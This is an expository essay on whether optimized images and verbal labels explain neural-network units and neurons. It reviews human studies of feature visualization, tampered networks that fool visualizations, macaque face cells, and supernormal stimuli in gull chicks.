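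The weight given to each level of activation can change the conclusion about a unit's typical function. Suppose a unit has an activation of about 10 on 0.1% of inputs, 6 on 1%, 2 on 10%, and zero on the rest. The three bands contribute 0.01, 0.06 and 0.2 to its average activation. The strongest band supplies only about 4% of the total, so a description based on it could be accurate and still miss most of the unit's output. But if activations below 5 don't affect later units, the weakest band can be excluded, and the strongest supplies about 14% of what remains. To choose the right weights, a researcher needs to know how the unit affects the rest of the network.

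## What an optimized image tells people about a unit

Researchers compute optimized images because they want to understand units, so somebody eventually has to look at the picture and draw a conclusion. Suppose a search produces a picture full of feathers. A researcher could then make three claims:

1. The picture drives the unit hard.
2. People can say what the picture shows, and they agree on "feathers".
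3. The word "feathers" predicts how the unit will respond to new images, such as photographs of a parrot and a fern.

Each claim can fail even when the one before it holds. An unregularized search finds noise that strongly activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, but nobody can say what the noise shows. The sentences that most activated BERT's neuron 221 were easy to describe, but each description fitted only one collection of text. The picture explains the unit only if the prediction about new images is right, and researchers need experiments with people to test that prediction.

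### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on a network's intermediate layers. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either optimized with Olah and colleagues' method or taken from ImageNet photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly.

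The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on 64% of trials with optimized images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those with experience of such networks did no better than those without.

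The comparison may favour photographs over optimized images, because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is a good reason to test with photographs. But the test doesn't show whether optimized images are better guides to a unit's behaviour on other kinds of input.

### Covering part of a photograph

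Supporters of optimized images argue that they can separate features that usually appear together. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so people may not be able to tell from photographs which of the two a unit responds to. If an optimized image shows only the eyes, it should help people predict how the unit will respond when somebody covers part of a photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered a different part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square. One position lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

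| Help available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |

People did better than chance without any reference images, probably because the main object in a photograph often matters to the unit. Optimized images raised accuracy by seven percentage points, about as much as reference photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so the workers' carelessness cannot explain the small benefit.

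The experiment provides no evidence for the supposed advantage of optimized images. But a large square can cover several features at once, so someone with a precise idea of what drives the unit might have had little chance to use that idea.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Newer networks might be easier to understand because they have more units to devote to separate features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

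With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and neither size nor extra training data improved it. Optimized images were less helpful in every case, though they helped significantly more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one.

These results came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with optimized images then fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

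The activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that a unit's very strongest responses formed a separate group with a different cause. Such a group would have made the harder test unfair. People who had seen the optimized images could recognize the extremes but could say little about the rest of the unit's range.

Even the scores on the easy version may be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which show almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. They could often rule out one photograph because it resembled the least activating references.

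Photographs helped people more than optimized images even without this shortcut. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimized image. The shortcut might still account for some of the gap they found when they included weak images, if weakly activating photographs are easier to use than weakly activating optimized images.

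Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. They studied sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw an optimized image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Some clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

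The clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50, so people could often predict where a feature would appear. DINOv2 scored lowest, and descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. Yet people were more confident about its features than about any other network's, so confidence in a description is a poor sign that it is right. Because participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, the experiment cannot show how much the optimized image contributed.

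The visualization method may matter too. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, describes a study in which 174 people did the two-photograph task under conditions that included MACO images, images from Olah and colleagues' method, and no images. Accuracy depended on both the visualization and the network.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automatic measures are cheaper, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the established ones for vision features did not correlate with one another or with a score for verbal descriptions that the researchers had checked in a user study.

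### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's optimized image had nothing to do with its response to photographs. They began with two units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They then trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. A new unit, A, combines them in a way that can be written as

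B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number, such as 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 9 and D = 1. E is 1, so B is 0, C is 9 and A is 9. During a visualization search E is 0, which turns C off and makes A equal to D. The gradient then comes only from the doughnut unit, so the search produces a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

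Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit across the last layer and could make the units' optimized images show whatever they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a method that needs no classifier. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added "silent units", which stay at zero for every training photograph and turn on only at the much higher activations that optimized images reach. All 512 units in the layer then had almost the same optimized image, and accuracy on photographs did not change.

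These networks were built deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a doughnut circuit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such tampering may rarely be plausible and present it as a proof of concept. The possibility of tampering matters most to an outside auditor inspecting a network that someone else trained. The silent units are harder to dismiss as a special case, because they exploit a gap that already exists in ordinary networks. Optimized images push units far beyond the activations that photographs produce, so photographs can't be used to check how the units behave at those levels.

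### Optimized images in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered InceptionV1 to see whether the problem arises without tampering. They computed an optimized image for each category in the last layer, such as "cat", and recorded the activity it caused in every earlier layer. They measured how closely this activity matched the activity caused by photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is that between photographs of different categories.

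The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, an optimized image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The altered networks show that optimized images can fail to reflect a network's normal behaviour, and this comparison shows that optimized images and photographs are processed along largely different paths in an unaltered network. It doesn't show that the optimized image misrepresents what the unit responds to. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky as well as wings, so an image containing only wings would score lower on similarity than another photograph, even if the unit responded only to wings. The test also covered only one network and one visualization method.

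Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The pictures still carry some information, since people used them to reach 82% in the two-photograph task. Geirhos and colleagues also call them useful, and recommend using them to suggest ideas about a unit and other methods to confirm those ideas.

### The limits of knowing only the extremes

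A better search would still leave some problems. Geirhos and colleagues ask what someone could predict if they knew a unit's extremes perfectly, meaning the inputs that give its highest and lowest activations and the values of both. Someone who always guesses that a new input's activation is halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of functions, including neural networks, no way of using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

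Two units can reach their minimum and maximum at the same inputs but respond differently to others. Suppose pixels a and b range from 0 to 1, and the units' activations are 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b. Both units have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), but the input (1, 0) gives 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Someone who knows only the extremes therefore cannot tell which unit they have. The extremes are enough in only a few cases, such as a linear unit with a single pixel, where every other value lies on the straight line between the two known points.

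Fixing the energy would give the two units different best stimuli. But as with the ramp-shaped face cells, someone could infer the rest of a unit's behaviour from its best stimulus only if they already knew that the unit was linear.

The theorem concerns guarantees about a prediction's largest error on any possible input. A description could be right for nearly every photograph and still fail this standard because of one strange image, so the theorem is compatible with the human experiments. It rules out trusting a description based on the maximum alone, without knowing more about the function or testing the description on other images.

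### Images evolved from face cells

Physiologists have relied for decades on one such verbal description, "face cell". Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested this description with images that XDREAM had evolved using the firing of macaque neurons. They used 39 images from sites in IT that responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects, and 47 from sites that responded more to other objects.

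The evolved images activated the face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One site fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images. Bardon and colleagues then showed the pictures to people in six online experiments. In two of them, participants judged whether the image contained a face and rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

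| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved from face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved from other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces show that the generator could produce a recognizable face, so its limited style does not explain the low scores. The images from face cells did look slightly more like faces than those from other cells. When people could label the face-cell images with any common noun, they chose "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" 4% of the time.

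Among natural images, the cells tended to fire more to those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved images drove the cells hardest but got low ratings, so "face" is a bad predictor of the cells' strongest responses. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that are common in faces but can also occur without a face.

### Illusory faces

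People often see faces in objects such as a belt or a frying pan when the parts line up like two eyes and a mouth. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used this illusion to separate facial arrangement from actual facial features. They showed eight macaques 100 pictures with illusory faces and 100 matched pictures of the same kinds of object without them, and recorded from 208 sites in central IT and 163 in anterior IT.

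Face cells fired more to the illusory faces than to the matched objects. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues cut the pictures into quarters and either shuffled them, which destroys the arrangement, or showed only the quarters containing the "eyes". They measured how much of the difference between illusory faces and matched objects remained, both in the cells' firing and in people's ratings of how easily they saw a face.

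| Version of the picture | Central IT | Anterior IT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| "Eye" quarters alone | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The human result for shuffled quarters comes from people who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces. The arrangement mattered most to people, while the parts that served as eyes accounted for most of the cells' preference. A model fitted only to responses to ordinary objects also predicted which sites would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two areas. The cells therefore seem to respond to shapes and contrasts that many objects share.

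These percentages are shares of a small effect. Before any cutting, the average difference for face cells was 0.3 standard deviations in central IT and 0.53 in anterior IT. A site counted as a face cell only if the difference between real faces and other objects was more than 1. Real faces might engage the cells in ways that an egg yolk in a pan does not.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* helps with this doubt because it used real faces. The researchers swapped eyes, mouths and outer faces between photographs of ten monkeys and recorded from 208 face-selective neurons. Most neurons depended mainly on one part, and particular combinations of parts explained very little of their firing. Some kept responding to their preferred part even when it filled only 0.3% of the picture. This strengthens the case that face-selective neurons respond to parts rather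 than to their arrangement, although the parts here were real facial features.

### Defending the label

Many physiologists call a neuron a "face cell" if it responds more to faces than to the other objects they tested, and Bardon and colleagues use the term this way too. The name would be wrong if it meant a cell that fires only to faces, because the evolved images show that these cells also fire to other things.

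A stronger defence is based on the cells' function. In a monkey's normal surroundings, the features that excite these cells may come mostly from faces, so the cells could help the animal find faces even though an artificial image that isn't a face can also excite them. Bardon and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that no measurement of tuning can settle it. Experimenters would have to change the cells' activity and test how this affects the animal's perception.

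The most informative result would be that silencing the cells makes a monkey worse at detecting faces but no worse at detecting other objects with similar round, dark parts. Existing evidence does not point to an effect so specific to faces. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating face-selective neurons also affected the perception of other objects.

Researchers also need to compare cells and perception in the same species, because both sets of experiments compared the responses of monkey neurons with the judgements of people. Monkeys may see a face in the evolved images, or may find an isolated "eye" as face-like as the whole picture. Experimenters could train monkeys to report faces and then show them these images, or evolve images from face-selective neurons in human patients and ask those patients what they see. It is also possible that a large group of cells represents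 faces as a category even if no single cell does.

A list of parts may also be an incomplete description of a unit. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone report in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that category-selective neurons are also sensitive to relationships between objects that occur regularly in the animal's experience.

### One word for one cell

A label such as "face cell" makes it easy to mistake a unit for a grandmother cell, the idea that inspired Le and colleagues' search for a face detector. *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* (Bhalla, 2022), a commentary on the evolved images, gives the standard objection. If one cell stood for your grandmother, losing it would leave you unable to recognize her. The brain would also need spare cells for every grandmother it might meet, perhaps separate ones for each angle and expression.

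A one-word label suggests that a cell responds to only one thing and that no other cell does, though few researchers defend this idea outright. The label leaves out the cell's weaker responses and all the other cells that respond to the same thing. Suppose a cell responds strongly to 90% of faces and 5% of other objects, and faces make up 5% of what the animal looks at. It then responds strongly to a face 4.5% of the time and to another object 4.75% of the time. "Face cell" is a natural name for it, yet more than half of its strong responses are to other objects.

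The same temptation applies to the human "Jennifer Aniston neurons", whose name comes from reports of cells that responded to pictures of one particular person. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports neurons that encode identity through features of the face. Researchers have traditionally thought that neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus signal who a person is, whatever the visual details.

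A label can describe a unit's best stimulus accurately and still be wrong about what the unit is for. Bhalla recounts a 1988 experiment in which Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to tell bumps from hollows by their shading. Units in its middle layers learned to respond to edges and orientations, much like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Anyone recording from them would have called them edge detectors, although nobody had trained the network to find edges.

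Labels for artificial features can also hide exceptions. *DECODE* (2026) describes "feature absorption", in which a feature seems to follow one concept but stays inactive for some arbitrary cases, where another feature becomes active instead. For example, a "bird" feature might not activate for penguins. Checking that the feature's strongest examples are all birds would not reveal this. A researcher would have to test many kinds of bird and look for those that don't activate the feature.

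Bardon and colleagues object to such "word models" because they are ambiguous and hard to prove wrong. A longer description can be easier to test. If a physiologist says that a cell responds to small, dark, round parts on a lighter background, others can check the claim with a button, a clock and a face with closed eyes.

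## Supernormal stimuli in animal behaviour and optimized images

The images that Bardon and colleagues studied activated face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did, although few people saw faces in them. Decades earlier, biologists had found a similar effect in whole animals, which can react more strongly to an artificial object, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the natural object it exaggerates. A famous example is a thin red rod that gull chicks peck more than a model of a parent's head.

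### A red rod with white bands

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. Chicks peck at the bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that such innate behaviour depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. For instance, a robin defending its territory attacks a tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

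If only a few features matter, an experimenter can change them one at a time. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck did this with model heads shown to newly hatched herring gull chicks. In 1950 they reported that a model with a long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective object was a long, thin red rod without a head, with three white bands near its pointed tip.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species. Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked a flat card model of an adult's head.

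She then gave 22 other chicks the same card head with one feature of the rod added at a time.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a mostly red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 |

The four separate increases add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the plain head. The stripes account for more than half of the total.

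A third series removed one feature at a time, leaving heads with three of the four. Removing the stripes again reduced pecking the most. But in this series the plain head (20.1 pecks) and the rod (22.0) did not differ significantly. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. The size of a supernormal effect can therefore depend on what else the animal has just seen.

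### Baerends's eggs

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied how gulls recognize their eggs. In the 1950s and 1960s he made about two hundred fake eggs, including square and giant ones, and substituted them for real eggs in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, gulls ignored a flat egg beside the nest but tried hard to retrieve a large one, even a square one if it had rounded corners.

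According to the museum's account, the gulls also cared little about colour or spots. Ross-Smith, however, cites studies of herring gulls and other birds that reported supernormal responses to particular colours as well as sizes. Size is the clearer case because a giant egg exaggerates a single, easily measured property.

### Tinbergen's changing account of the red spot

The history of Tinbergen's experiment on the colour of the bill spot is less straightforward. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left some of his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the sheets with what Tinbergen later published.

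Tinbergen had shown chicks yellow-billed models with spots of various colours. In the original data, a black spot drew more pecks than a red one, although biologists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to having presented the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted the data to correct for this. Over the years, his descriptions of when and how he had done the experiment also came to differ from the records. Ten Cate discusses whether expectancy bias, the influence of what a researcher expects to find, played a part. *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a news report in *Nature* comparing the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary" with each telling.

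Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the models. When they presented the red spot more often than the others, it was not the chicks' favourite, and they lost interest in it disproportionately. When they presented all the models equally often, the chicks preferred red and ranked the others in the same order as before. Tinbergen's correction was therefore reasonable, although he had never run the experiment he later described.

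The replication supports a preference for red spots but did not include the rod. It also shows that habituation can obscure which stimulus an animal prefers, much as adaptation can distort the results of a search that keeps showing a neuron the images it responds to most strongly.

### Preferences that selection never bounded

One explanation of supernormal stimuli is that natural selection shapes a preference only over the range of objects that animals meet. Suppose a gull's eggs are 65 to 75 millimetres long, and the pebbles near its nest are all smaller. A gull that prefers the largest round object will always choose an egg over a pebble, and so will a gull whose preference peaks at 70 millimetres. Selection does not favour either rule, because neither gull ever meets a 120-millimetre egg. If a biologist offers them a fake egg of that size, only the first gull will prefer it to a real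 one.

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it does not decrease anywhere in the interval considered, so the label depends on the range tested. Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick on 54 chicks. The average number of pecks rose from 13.3 for the thinnest rod to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 for the thickest. If she had stopped at 4.5 millimetres, the preference for thicker rods would have looked open-ended.

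Such a hidden preference may be a by-product of how the nervous system works. Ross-Smith cites simulations in which simple neural networks had such biases for no adaptive reason. A preference can also carry over from another activity, such as feeding. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, possibly because red indicates nutritious food.

### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. In peak shift, an animal learns to respond to a rewarded stimulus and not to a similar, unrewarded one. It then responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by a larger amount.

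Two overlapping curves can produce the effect. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking a disc 60 millimetres wide and nothing for pecking a disc of 50 millimetres. Each lesson spreads to discs of similar size s, so reward creates an excitatory gradient E and its absence an inhibitory gradient I:

E(s) = 10 · exp(−(s − 60)² / 200)

I(s) = 5 · exp(−(s − 50)² / 200)

The bird's response is E − I.

| Disc width (mm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
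|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.07 | 5.00 | 1.07 |
| 55 | 8.82 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| 60 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 6.97 |
| 63 | 9.56 | 2.15 | 7.41 |
| 70 | 6.07 | 0.68 | 5.39 |
| 75 | 3.25 | 0.22 | 3.03 |

At 60 millimetres the excitatory curve is level, but the inhibitory curve is still falling. A slightly larger disc therefore loses almost no excitation and escapes some of the inhibition. The response peaks where the two curves have the same slope:

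(s − 60) · E(s) = (s − 50) · I(s)

The solution is about 62.9 millimetres. If the unrewarded disc were 40 millimetres wide, the curves would overlap less and the peak would lie at about 61 millimetres. If it were wider than the rewarded disc, the peak would shift towards smaller discs.

With these curves, the exaggeration is modest. The best disc draws only 6% more response than the rewarded one, and a 75-millimetre disc draws less than half as much. If the preference were open-ended, the response would keep rising as the stimulus became more exaggerated.

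Peak shift in this form can't explain why Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched chicks preferred the rod, because nobody had trained them to tell bills from anything else. Some researchers still regard peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same, since in both cases an animal extends an existing response to a new stimulus. On that view, selection over generations could shape an innate preference in the same way that training shapes a learned one.

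### Explanations of the rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill from below, which a chick crouching in the nest would see as narrow with a long red mark. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, which drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the head in profile. The chicks did aim better at the underside, missing the spot with 11% of pecks, compared with 19% for the profile. But the extra pecking at the rod increased with age, whereas Tinbergen and Perdeck had supposed the view from below mattered only at the first feed.

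Chicks also do not simply prefer whatever looks most like a parent. Stripes were the rod's most powerful feature, yet the large gulls in this group have no white stripes on their bills. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that tern chicks pecked more at a bill with the black tip that adults have in winter than at the plain red bill their parents have in the breeding season.

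The effect of shape also varies between species. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, gave nine laughing gull chicks a model with a long, thin bill. It drew 20.7 pecks a minute, compared with 26.8 for the normal bill. The difference was not significant, but the long, thin bill showed no sign of the advantage that Tinbergen and Perdeck had found in herring gulls.

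Ross-Smith suggests that the rod looks like food. Very young chicks eat many worms, which are thin, ringed and often reddish. In her feeding tests, chicks chose items that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. She also cites an experiment in which chicks called to model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. The evidence is suggestive, but she could not rule out that the preference is a by-product with no function.

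If she is right, biologists have spent decades calling the rod an exaggerated bill when the chicks were treating it as a worm. They knew which object drew the strongest response, but they could not tell from that alone which natural object the chicks took it for.

### From gull chicks to single cells

With both gull chicks and optimized images, a detector shaped on a limited range of inputs may respond more strongly to something outside that range. Evolution shaped the chick's detector, training shaped the network's, and both evolution and experience shaped the tuning of a neuron in IT. Evolved images that drew stronger responses than every photograph tested fit this description, as does the earlier two-pixel unit that responded most to an alternating patch, which photographs rarely contain.

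The comparison doesn't help predict how the stronger stimulus should look. Tinbergen and Perdeck changed a handful of features they could name, and Ross-Smith could trace nearly all of the rod's advantage in one series to four of them. A search for an optimized image varies thousands of numbers at once, so it can end in a pattern that exaggerates nothing recognizable, such as the noise related to adversarial examples. The rod's stripes don't exaggerate any part of a gull's bill either, but people can see the stripes and test them separately.

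The responses also differ. Pecking is the behaviour of a whole animal, and it depends on hunger, coordination and what the chick has recently seen. An optimized image raises the response of one cell, or of a few neighbouring ones. Other cells may respond differently to the same image, so the animal may not react to it at all. To call an evolved image a supernormal face in Tinbergen's sense, experimenters would have to show that monkeys react to it more strongly than to a real face, for example by looking at it longer.

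### Predictions that could fail

Upinder Bhalla's *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* compares the evolved images directly with the gull experiments, although it loosely describes the rod as a stick with an exaggerated red dot. Bhalla reasons that if something other than a face excites a face cell more than faces do, then a combination of features must trigger the cell, rather than "faceness". Caricatures, such as faces with enormous eyes, would have counted against his argument, but the search mostly didn't produce them.

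The gull experiments also support the earlier point that a face cell may help a monkey find faces even if other things excite it. Chicks peck at the rod even though it is not a bill, but pecking is still part of how they get food from their parents.

Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, extends the comparison to art. He describes feature visualizations as superstimuli for a network, "simplified, off-distribution inputs" that activate it intensely. He proposes that artists do something similar for human vision by trial and error. They cannot compute a gradient, so they judge each stroke by its effect and learn from other artists. If general abilities are enough for pictures to have this effect, people should understand stylized pictures without training in art.

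That prediction could fail, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the 1960s, two professors kept their son away from pictures until he was 19 months old, apart from some brief accidental exposure. He recognized line drawings at once. Evans calls the findings on adults from cultures without visual art more equivocal. But recognizing a drawing does not show that it is a superstimulus, which would have to excite the visual system more than the real object does.

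Evans also worries that networks produce art-like images because they learn from photographs, which people have already framed and processed for other people to look at. He suggests training a network on shaky binocular video, which is closer to what a person sees. If that network's optimized images no longer resembled art, his case would be weaker.

Evans notes that Deep Dream, which optimizes an image to excite a whole layer, tends to produce dogs when the network has learned to distinguish 120 breeds, and arches and windows when it has learned to recognize places. This shows that training affects the images, but not that they exaggerate the differences the network had to learn, as peak shift would predict. To test that prediction, a researcher could train one network to tell wolves from huskies and another to tell the same wolves from foxes, then maximize the raw "wolf" score in each.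 If peak shift is a good model, the first image should exaggerate what separates wolves from huskies, and the second what separates them from foxes. If both networks produce the same wolf, the research on gull chicks and pecking birds does little to explain it.
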